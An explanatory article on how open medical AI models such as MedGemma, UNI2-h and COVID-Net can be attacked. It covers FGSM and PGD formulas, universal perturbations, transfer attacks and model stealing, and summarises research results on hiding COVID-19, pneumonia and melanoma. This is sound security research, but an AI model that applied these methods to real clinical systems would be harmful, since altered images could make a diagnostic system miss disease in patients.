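# Open medical AI models as a source of attacks: white-box access, transfer and model stealing

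## What open medical models are and what an attacker gains from them

An open medical AI model is a machine-learning model for medical images or text that its developers let other people download. The download consists mainly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. Researchers use these models to check published results, and hospitals and companies build their own systems on them. An attacker can use the weights to calculate how to alter an image so that the model misreads it, then try the altered image on a clinical product that resembles the model. The attacker can also use the model as a starting point for copying a product whose maker keeps its weights secret.

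Many developers release open medical models as reference implementations, or reference models: working examples, usually code and weights, that other people can run, test and improve. The developers of COVID-Net, a chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19, presented their networks this way in 2020. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, as a starting point that developers should validate and adapt, and says its outputs should not directly inform diagnosis or treatment. These warnings make whoever builds a clinical product responsible for it. But a company that adapts MedGemma, as some health organisations already have, has a system that still contains much of the published model.

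### Degrees of openness

For the most closed models, the developer publishes only a paper that outlines the design and reports test scores. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) counts Google's Med-PaLM and AMIE among these proprietary medical models. Some developers of closed models offer access through an API, which lets users send inputs and receive outputs without holding the weights, as Google did with its earlier tool for CT scans. If the developer also publishes the code, outsiders can train a model of the same design, but they have to find their own data and will get different weights.

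The next degree is the gated release, in which applicants identify themselves and accept terms before they receive the weights. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, though the training data and some of the code may remain private. A fully open release includes everything, down to the data and each step of the training pipeline. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, released a set of medical language models this way in 2026. They published about 534,000 training examples, the code that produced them and the finished weights, and they started from general models whose own training data is public. Their best fully open model averaged 54.56% on five medical benchmarks, while the larger version of MedGemma, which can also be downloaded, averaged 63.75%.

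The weights matter most for the attacks in this field, because an attacker can compute an attack from them without seeing the training data. Data and code are useful when the attacker wants to train a new model that resembles somebody else's.

### The terms of MedGemma 1.5 and UNI2-h

Google released MedGemma 1.5 on 13 January 2026. It has about four billion parameters and answers questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and medical text. Its image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which a language model uses to write the answer. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google froze the encoder, keeping its weights from MedGemma 1, and trained only the language part. Google also publishes a version of this encoder separately as MedSigLIP. Much of the training data is private, including 605,732 chest X-rays with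 reports from an Indian hospital system and 282,963 CT studies from a chain of American imaging centres. Google's *Frequently asked questions* therefore describe the models as "open-weight, not open-source".

MedGemma's weights can be downloaded in a few clicks from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A user logs in and accepts the terms, and Google's *MedGemma model card* carries the notice "Requests are processed immediately." litert-community's *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT*, a conversion of version 1.5 for Android phones, has the same access process. Hugging Face calls this a gate, but nobody examines the requests, so MedGemma belongs with the open-weight models. The weights take up about 6.4 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, which a single ordinary graphics card can hold.

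Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), users may modify MedGemma, redistribute it and build commercial products on it. Anyone who redistributes it must pass on the restrictions and, where the law requires it, seek authorisation from a health regulator. The terms contain no general ban on clinical use, but they prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. They also cover any "Model Derivative", which includes a model trained on MedGemma's outputs to perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy.

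Computing an attack for a malicious purpose would very probably breach Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bars users from facilitating crimes and from interfering with services. But Google has little chance of noticing. It advertises that the models can run on a local machine without any data leaving it, which protects patient privacy but also means that no outside party sees what a user computes. The policy gives Google grounds for a claim after the fact but does not technically prevent anyone from computing an attack.

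UNI2-h is a narrower model with stricter terms. Mahmood Lab, a pathology AI group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, built it as an encoder for microscope images of tissue. According to the lab's *Model Card for UNI*, the network has 681 million parameters and learned from over 200 million image tiles cut from hundreds of thousands of private slides. It turns each 224 × 224 pixel tile into 1,536 features. Other developers then train a small classifier on those features, for example to tell tumour from healthy tissue.

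To obtain UNI2-h, an applicant must give a full name, an affiliation and a research purpose, and register with an institutional email address, since the laboratory refuses Gmail and similar accounts. The licence allows only non-commercial academic research, and every user has to register individually, even within one organisation. Users may not redistribute the weights, and they need prior approval to make money from any model trained on UNI2-h's outputs. This last clause matters because the laboratory also offers ready-made features for three well-known slide collections, under similar conditions, in the *Dataset Card for UNI2-h Pretrained Features*. Someone with both the slides and the features could train an imitation of the encoder without access to its weights. The company Bioptimus, which makes the competing pathology encoder H-Optimus-1, similarly offers gated weights to academics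 and has a separate arrangement for commercial users.

A gate of this kind filters out casual and anonymous users, but it controls access only to the original copy. In July 2026 a third party's Hugging Face page, *UNI2-h (RLX staging)*, offered the same weights without an application form and recorded 6,278 downloads in a month. The uploader asked users to respect the laboratory's terms but did not mention having permission to redistribute the weights. The laboratory's own page recorded 168,209 downloads in a month, so the gate has not kept the official audience small either. Anyone who has the file can do the same calculations on it as on MedGemma.

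### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. On a medical image, the alteration can be too faint for a radiologist to see. The two standard methods for computing adversarial examples both use the gradient, which developers also need to train a model.

Suppose an image is a list x of n pixel values with correct label y, and the model has weights θ. The loss J(θ, x, y) grows as the model's answer moves away from y. In training, developers compute how J changes with θ and adjust θ to make J smaller. An attacker keeps θ fixed and instead computes how J changes with x. The result, written ∇ₓJ, is a list of numbers g₁, …, gₙ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. Standard deep-learning software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network if it has the weights.

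The attacker now adds a perturbation η to the image, under the rule that no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. For small changes the loss roughly follows a straight line:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

Every term in the sum involves a single pixel, so the attacker can maximise each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best move is to raise the pixel by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. This gives the altered image x̃:

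x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The function "sign" replaces each number in the list with +1, −1 or 0. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this formula as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Suppose a classifier takes an image of three pixels, computes the score z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, converts it to a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and reports disease when z is above zero. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) comes from a sick patient. Its score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 57%, so the classifier reports disease. The gradient of the usual logarithmic loss is about (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43), and its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.4). The new score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.3, the probability falls to 43%, and the classifier reports that the patient is healthy. There are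 eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.1, and only two of them change the classifier's answer. With the gradient, an attacker can find the more damaging of the two without trial and error.

In a real image, the change to each pixel can be far smaller because the effects add up over many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the weights of a linear model have average size m, changing each of n input values by at most ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each weight has size 0.001 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. The score then moves by 0.59, about as much as in the three-pixel case. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would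 typically move it by about 0.0015.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget was large, a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily at that level.

A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treated it as the stronger, multi-step version of FGSM. One step looks like this:

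xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript counts steps, so xᵗ is the image after t steps, and x⁰ can be the original. The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest value within the budget. With ε = 0.1, a pixel that started at 0.40 and has reached 0.53 goes back to 0.50. A single step with α = ε is FGSM.

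With either method, the attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer by replacing y with the desired label and subtracting the sign term instead of adding it. For a model that writes text, such as MedGemma, the loss can measure how far the model is from producing a chosen sentence. An encoder such as UNI2-h gives no diagnosis, but an attacker can still increase the distance between the features of the original image and those of the altered one.

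### What the attacker knows about the target

The target is the model an attacker wants to mislead or copy. An attacker who has its weights has white-box access and can run FGSM or PGD on it directly. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker often computes the attack on a surrogate, a different model that they hold, and then uses the altered image on the target. The attack transfers if that image also misleads the target. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) consider black-box attack the most realistic case in medical imaging.

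A published model can therefore help an attacker to very different degrees, depending on how the target relates to it.

| Relation to the published model | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is the published model itself | All the weights, and usually how the model expects images to be prepared | Run FGSM or PGD on an exact copy and confirm the error in advance | Whether the clinical software resizes, compresses or checks images first |
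| The target's developers fine-tuned it from the published model, or put their own classifier on its encoder | The architecture and starting weights; the encoder's final weights too, if the developers froze it | Attack the shared part and count on the error reaching the output | How far later training changed the weights, and how the private classifier uses the features |
| The target is unrelated but does a similar task | The task and image type, perhaps the architecture or a public training dataset | Use the published model as a surrogate and count on transfer | Whether the two models share the same weaknesses |
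| The attacker can only query the target | The target's answers to chosen inputs, sometimes with probabilities | Search for an attack through repeated queries, or train a copy on the answers | Query limits, cost and the chance of detection |

The cases can overlap. An attacker who can query an unrelated product may compute candidate images on a surrogate and use the queries only to check which ones work. Definitions of white-box access also vary slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, generally defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and calls those with partial knowledge grey-box. By that definition, even a MedGemma user does not have white-box access. For adversarial examples, however, NIST requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which the download includes.

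Publishers of reference models hope developers will fine-tune them, so fine-tuned models are important targets to study. For sorting images into categories, Google advises developers to keep the encoder's weights frozen and train a small classifier on its features, and Mahmood Lab lists the same use first for UNI2-h. This saves data and computing time, but a finished product may then contain the published encoder unchanged, with only a small private classifier on top.

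An attacker in any of the four positions still needs insider access or a breach to get an altered image to the target. Bortsova and colleagues point to people who work in the healthcare system and have a financial motive, such as a provider who wants an insurer's software to approve a treatment, and to outsiders who break into poorly protected image servers.

Three risks follow from publication. In a direct attack, the target runs the published weights, so the attacker can test everything beforehand. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on an open model and uses it against a product whose maker has published nothing, but has to hope that the two models are similar enough. In extraction, or model stealing, the attacker sends a closed model many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy to reproduce them. This need not involve making the model misread an image. The copy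 rarely has the same weights as the original, so researchers measure agreement, the share of test cases on which the two models give the same answer.

Nobody needs to extract a model that is free to download, so "stealing" MedGemma or UNI2-h can only mean breaking its licence, for instance by selling a product built on UNI2-h without approval or distributing a distilled copy of MedGemma without including Google's terms. This reveals no secret, but the publisher loses control over how the model is used and perhaps some income.

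However, an open model can help an attacker steal a closed one. An attacker who starts from published medical weights has a network that already represents X-rays or tissue slides well, and only has to fine-tune it until its outputs match the target's. NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. The attacker can use the finished copy as a surrogate for the target, and it may be a better surrogate than the original public model because it was trained to imitate the target.

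## Experiments on the released models themselves

Researchers can test a direct attack on a downloaded copy of a published model. A group at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan did so in May 2020 with COVID-Net and later used the same method on models for skin, retinal and chest images.

### COVID-Net and its purpose

COVID-Net sorts a chest X-ray into one of three classes: normal, pneumonia from another cause, or COVID-19. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) presented it in *COVID-Net* as a screening aid when laboratory tests were scarce and slow. Most hospitals had X-ray machines but too few radiologists to read the images. The developers required the network to detect at least 80% of COVID-19 cases. They also required at least 80% of its COVID-19 alarms to be correct, so that false alarms would not overwhelm clinics.

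Most comparable systems were closed at the time, but COVID-Net's developers wanted other people to improve on theirs, so they published the code, the weights and the scripts for assembling the training data, called COVIDx, from public collections. The project's code page, *COVID-Net* (2020), calls the networks "reference models" at a research stage and warns against using them for direct clinical diagnosis. *CovidAID* (2020), which presents another X-ray classifier, describes COVID-Net as the only approach with an open-source, actively maintained tool that could recognise both COVID-19 and other pneumonia.

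The developers released two new versions, COVIDNet-CXR Small and COVIDNet-CXR Large, on 15 April 2020. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto report in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (2020) that they copied both networks and the dataset on 1 May. They posted their first results three weeks later.

### How a universal perturbation works

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each image, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt a hospital's whole stream of X-rays would have to intercept every image and run the calculation on it. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes a model to make errors when added to almost any image, so the attacker computes it once and then only has to add it to each image.

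The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why such a pattern can exist. Adding (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) to any image lowers its score by 0.6, so every patient with a score between 0 and 0.6 now gets a healthy result. The same pattern can't turn a healthy result into a diagnosis, because it always lowers the score.

The direction that most quickly changes a deep network's answer differs from image to image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that these directions overlap a great deal. They computed the smallest change that altered a network's answer for each of many photographs, and extracted the 100 directions that these changes had most in common. A random pattern built from those directions changed the answer on nearly 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an ordinary random pattern of the same size and 85%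 for a pattern optimised for the purpose.

To build such a pattern, an attacker needs a classifier C whose gradients they can compute and a set of sample images. They look for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε, and C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for most images x

Here ‖v‖ is the size of the pattern and ε is the perturbation budget. The search starts with v = 0 and goes through the sample images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the model's answer on an image, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes an extra change Δv that pushes this image across the boundary to a different answer, and adds it to the pattern:

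v ← Π(v + Δv)

As in PGD, the projection Π brings the result back within the budget. A correction for one image can undo an earlier success on another, so the algorithm usually makes several passes. But because the directions overlap, the corrections tend to add up rather than cancel out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 500 photographs, half as many as the 1,000 categories the network distinguished, to build a pattern that changed its answer on more than 30% of new images.

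Hirano and colleagues computed each correction with FGSM and kept it only if it changed the model's answer. The same method also gave them a targeted version, in which every correction pushes the image towards one label chosen in advance.

### Results of the attack on COVID-Net

Hirano and colleagues built their patterns from the 13,569 training images in COVIDx and tested them on 231 other images, of which 100 were normal, 100 showed other pneumonia and 31 showed COVID-19. They limited the size of the pattern to 1% or 2% of the size of an average image. Half of the tests measured size as the largest change to any single pixel, and the other half as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. By the first measure, a 2% limit allowed each pixel to change by fewer than five brightness levels, since the brightest pixel in an image averaged 237. They judged both kinds of pattern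 almost imperceptible, though they report no test with radiologists. As a control, they added random patterns of the same size.

| Network | Budget | Images misclassified with universal perturbation | Images misclassified with random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR Small | 1% | 58.0–64.9% | 0.4–1.3% |
| COVIDNet-CXR Small | 2% | 87.4% | 13.4–16.0% |
| COVIDNet-CXR Large | 1% | 77.1–81.0% | 3.5–3.9% |
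| COVIDNet-CXR Large | 2% | 85.7% | 19.9–22.1% |

The ranges cover both ways of measuring size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a budget of about 4% to get similar rates on ordinary photographs. Hirano and colleagues suggest that COVID-Net is easier to mislead because chest X-rays look much more alike than photographs do, so many of them may lie close to the boundary between two answers.

The breakdown by class shows that, at 2%, both networks labelled almost all the normal and pneumonia images as COVID-19. A model that gives this answer for every image is wrong on the 200 of 231 test images that do not show COVID-19, an error rate of 86.6%, and right about all 31 patients who have the disease. The error rate therefore depends on the mix of patients. If half of them had COVID-19, the same attack would produce an error rate of about 50%.

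The reported rates differ slightly from 86.6%, probably because of how the researchers counted. They define the rate as the share of images that do not receive their true label. But random noise at 1% had a reported rate of only 0.4% on the Small network, which had already mislabelled 7.4% of the unaltered images. The figures make more sense as the share of images whose label changed. Before the attack, the Large network labelled 33 images COVID-19, three of them wrongly. This left 198 that could switch to COVID-19, or 85.7% of the 231 images.

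Hirano and colleagues give two possible reasons why the images were classified as COVID-19. Only 152 of the training images showed COVID-19, so an algorithm that tries to change as many answers as possible does best by pushing every image into that rare class. The developers had also given COVID-19 cases extra weight in training, which may have made the model's COVID-19 decision more sensitive to small changes.

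COVID-Net also made this error without any attack when it was given images from other sources. *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* tested the published network on a separate collection of X-rays, and the network classified almost all of them as COVID-19. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients, fell from 0.85 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia* cites an earlier test on 852 images, in which COVID-Net recognised 99.29% of the COVID-19 cases but only 0.23% of the normal ones. A hospital using the network on images from its own scanners might therefore have struggled to tell an attack from an ordinary failure.

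### Hidden cases and false alarms

In the targeted attacks, the researchers chose the label. At 2%, between 93.9% and 100% of the test images received that label. When the researchers chose "normal" or "other pneumonia", nearly all the real COVID-19 cases were classified that way.

At 1%, the attack rarely hid a COVID-19 case. The success rates still look high because they include images that already belonged to the target class. When the attack limited the largest pixel change and aimed for "normal", the Small network labelled 150 of the 231 images (64.9%) as normal. A hundred of these were in fact normal. The other 50 or so were nearly all pneumonia cases, about half of the pneumonia images in the test. The network still recognised almost every COVID-19 case.

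A hidden COVID-19 case is more dangerous than a false alarm. An infectious patient with a normal result may go untreated and infect others, and nobody has an obvious reason to look at the image again. A network that labels everyone infected still finds every COVID-19 patient, but only 31 of its 231 positive results, or 13%, are correct, far below the 80% that the developers required. Patients may worry and isolate needlessly, and case counts become unreliable. However, staff would probably soon notice that every X-ray was coming back positive, and a laboratory test could correct individual results. An attacker with COVID-Net's weights could produce either error, but needed the larger budget to hide cases reliably.

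### Adversarial retraining

Hirano and colleagues then tried to make the Small network more resistant by adversarial retraining, which means fine-tuning a model on altered images with their correct labels. In each of five rounds, they computed ten universal perturbations against the current network, added them to half of the training images, and fine-tuned the network on the mixed set. They ended each round by computing a new perturbation against the fine-tuned network to see whether the attack still worked.

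The rate for the 2% attack fell from 87.4% to 22.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 90%. Most of the remaining errors were on pneumonia images, 45% of which the network still misread. Under the 1% attack that aims for "COVID-19", the share of images the network labelled "COVID-19" fell from 84.0% to 16.5%. This is close to the best possible result, since 13.4% of the test images do show COVID-19. The researchers did not report a test of retraining against patterns that hide COVID-19 cases.

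Retraining had helped much less in the earlier work on photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used similar retraining to reduce the attack's success rate against one network from 93.7% to 76.2%, but a second round raised it to 80.0%. A network retrained against one kind of pattern may still be vulnerable to others. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to produce plausible variations of an X-ray, instead of adding a small pattern to its pixels. The altered images changed the models' predictions substantially, but clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of them in a two-class task and 73.8% in a task with several diseases. Some researchers now try to detect altered images instead, as in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

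Even a successful repair does not fix copies that people have already downloaded, such as the one Hirano's group made on 1 May 2020. A company that built a product on the April weights would have to learn of the repair, download the new version, and repeat its fine-tuning and testing. Unlike the provider of a closed online service, the publisher of open weights cannot replace the model for all users at once. If the publisher releases the repaired weights, an attacker can compute new patterns against those too.

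### Skin, retinal and chest images

COVID-Net had an unusual design and very few COVID-19 images to learn from, so its weakness might have been unique to it. The group tested this in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). This time they fine-tuned general-purpose networks instead of downloading finished medical models. They took seven widely used public networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them to classify skin lesions into seven types, sort retinal scans into four classes, and detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Average accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3% for skin lesions, 95.8% for retinal scans and 98.4% for chest X-rays.

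All seven were vulnerable. The table shows the results for Inception V3, the network the group studied most closely. The percentages are the share of test images whose label changed.

| Images | Budget | Universal perturbation | Random pattern | New perturbation after retraining | Original perturbation on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 92.2% | 14.1% | 82.1% | about 45% |
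| Retinal scans | 6% | 70.2% | 1.0% | 13.1% | about 2% |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 81.7% | 2.4% | 46.7% | about 10% |

On the retinal scans, the attack again pushed nearly every image into one class. The four classes were equally common, so an attack that does this cannot change much more than 75% of the answers. On the chest X-rays, a single pattern largely reversed the model's answers, which no fixed pattern could do to a linear classifier. The model classified 80% of the normal images as pneumonia and 84% of the pneumonia images as normal.

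The targeted attacks also hid disease. A budget of only 2% was enough to make the Inception V3 model label 92% of pneumonia images as normal and 77% of melanomas as ordinary moles. The success rate sometimes depended on the network. Attacks aimed at the label "melanoma" succeeded on 94.4% of images with Inception V3 but on 40.4% with VGG16.

Retraining gave mixed results. It worked well for the retinal scans, although the network still misclassified about 40% of healthy retinas. The drop to 46.7% for chest X-rays is misleading, because the retrained network classified almost every image as normal. On skin lesions, retraining barely helped against the untargeted attack. It worked much better against targeted attacks, but those aimed at the melanoma label still succeeded on 30% of ordinary moles.

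### Building the attack without patient data

Hirano's group built all these patterns from medical training images, but many developers publish weights while keeping patient data private. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested whether withholding the data protects a model in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. They took the Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16 models from the 2021 experiments and built new patterns from 100,000 ordinary photographs, converted to greyscale for the retinal and chest models.

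The photographs were often enough to build an effective attack. With perturbations limited to 4%, patterns built from them made the Inception V3 model label 97.6% of chest X-rays as normal, against 99.3% with patterns built from medical images and 55.7% with random ones. The melanoma attack reached 97.1% with either kind of image. On VGG16, however, the melanoma attack built from photographs reached only 10.5%, close to the 8.8% of a random pattern. Untargeted attacks were generally weaker with photographs than with medical images.

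Minagi and colleagues attribute the result to fine-tuning, which changes a pretrained network only a little, so the medical model still reacts to photographs in much the same way as to medical images. To check this, they trained Inception V3 from scratch on the medical data alone. With a budget of 8%, patterns from photographs changed 50.0% of the answers on skin lesions, while patterns from medical images changed 92.7%. On retinal scans the two were equally effective, so training from scratch did not remove the weakness, and it lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2%.

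Keeping patient data private is still worthwhile for the patients' sake, but it does not prevent an attack by someone who has the weights.

Attackers can also build universal perturbations without the weights, but more slowly. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, did this by trying small random changes and keeping those that lowered the model's confidence in its original answers. On skin lesions, their pattern changed 78.8% of the Inception V3 model's answers, compared with 92.2% for the white-box version. On chest X-rays, it changed 41.8%, compared with 81.7%. The method also needs the model's confidence scores and up to ten million queries, because it runs for up to 5,000 steps and tests one or two changes on each of 1,000 sample images at every step. An attacker with the weights can do all of this work offline, without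 contacting the target.

### From a downloaded copy to a clinical system

White-box tests measure only what happens once an altered image has reached the model. They cannot show that anyone could put such an image into a hospital's system, or that the hospital's model resembles the downloaded one. Hirano and colleagues worked with image files and networks on their own computers, and did not test whether their patterns would still work after the processing that clinical software applies to an X-ray before it reaches a model.

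It is also unclear whether any hospital used the networks they attacked. AuntMinnie's *Red Hat, Darwin AI work to bring COVID AI to hospitals* reported that the software company Red Hat and DarwinAI, which had helped develop COVID-Net, were preparing the tool for clinical and research use, with a web interface for clinicians. This plan does not establish that any hospital later used COVID-Net to read patients' X-rays.

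An attack that works on the downloaded model may fail if the hospital uses a different one. The group tried patterns computed on Inception V3 against their other networks (last column of the table above). These networks had learned the same task from the same medical images, yet the patterns changed only about 10% of the answers on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Universal perturbations had transferred much better between networks for ordinary photographs, where a pattern computed on one network changed more than half of the answers on each of five others. Hirano and colleagues suspect that the small number of classes and the lack of colour in many medical images explain the difference. Poor transfer is not a general rule for medical models, however. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a pattern computed on UNI2-h also reduced accuracy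 with six other pathology encoders.

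## Controlled experiments on transfer between diagnostic models

Researchers study when attacks transfer by training both the surrogate and the target themselves. They can then vary one feature at a time, such as the architecture or training data, and measure how much of the attack's effect carries over.

### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who uses a surrogate moves the image in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives how much this raises the target's loss. The result is simplest when the budget ε limits the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel.

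Let s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at a given image and g the gradient of the target's loss. The best perturbation against the surrogate has size ε and points along s:

δ = ε · s / ‖s‖

Here ‖s‖ is the length of s. For small changes, the target's loss rises by δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ, which equals

ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε · ‖g‖, the most that any perturbation of this size can achieve. The cosine therefore gives the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer.

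Suppose the target's gradient has length 4, the perturbation size ε is 1, and the loss must rise by 2 before the diagnosis changes. A white-box attack raises the loss by 4, twice the required amount. An attack computed on a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's raises it by 2.4, so the attack transfers. With a cosine of 0.1, the loss rises by only 0.4, and the attacker would need a perturbation five times as large, which people might notice. A cosine of 0.1 is still far better than chance, since a random direction in a colour image with 150,528 values typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the gradient and would raise the loss by 0.01.

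When the budget limits each pixel separately, as it does for FGSM, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. Changing a pixel raises the target's loss if the two models' gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if the signs differ. The three-pixel classifier used earlier to explain FGSM computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and reports disease in the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.5). If a surrogate has the wrong sign for the third pixel only, the attack produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). The score falls from 0.3 to −0.1, so the attack still makes the classifier report a healthy patient. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second pixel instead, the attack produces (0.4, 0.3, 0.4) and fails because the score stays at 0.3.

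The length of the target's gradient depends only on the target, so a model whose loss changes slowly with its input is harder to attack from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested this on several kinds of classifier that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using different images to train surrogates and targets. For each kind, the version they had constrained more strongly in training had smaller gradients and withstood attack better. Simpler models also tended to make better surrogates. The loss of a complex model has many irregularities that depend on its particular training images, and an attack may exploit one that has no counterpart in the target.

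In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues explained transfer through decision boundaries, the points at which a model's answer changes. They started from images of digits and moved in the direction of an attack. On average, they reached the first network's boundary after a distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore typically cross both, and theirs had a size of 5. When they trained the second network to resist attacks, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, still too small to stop transfer.

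Several independent perturbations can each mislead both models. For two simple networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that misled the first, about 25 of which also misled the second. For two convolutional networks, the type that most medical image classifiers use, the figures were about 15 and 2. Transfer is common, but it does not always occur. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack.

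The cosine formula uses only the gradients at the original image, so a low cosine may understate how well a larger attack will transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image-recognition networks were almost perpendicular, yet their decision boundaries lined up very well. Two models can therefore react differently to tiny changes in an image but switch answers at about the same point as the changes grow. Reviews such as *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* nevertheless recommend the cosine as a useful guide, and name similar architecture as a main reason attacks transfer.

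### Tests on retinal, chest and tissue images

Bortsova and colleagues tested which similarities between surrogate and target models affect how well attacks transfer between medical classifiers. They used three public datasets: 88,702 retinal photographs, used to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral; 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings; and 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue, some containing breast cancer that had spread. For each task, they trained two widely used convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

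Their simulated attacker computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a surrogate model, without seeing the target's weights or sending it any queries. Most of the published results are averages over both attacks and both architectures.

Bortsova and colleagues tried six perturbation budgets and chose the largest that still looked subtle to them, about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. At this level the changes were almost imperceptible in the retinal and tissue images but already visible in the X-rays. They judged visibility by eye and with a standard measure of image similarity, and acknowledged that a blinded test with medical experts would have been better. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which kept the amount of noise the same but destroyed the pattern. The shuffled noise had almost no effect at this budget.

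They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones.

In the first experiment, all networks were trained on the same images, but some started with random weights and others with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. Developers of medical classifiers often start with ImageNet weights because this saves time and can improve accuracy.

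| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Architecture | AUC, retina | AUC, chest | AUC, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
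| Random | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | Same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random | ImageNet | Different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

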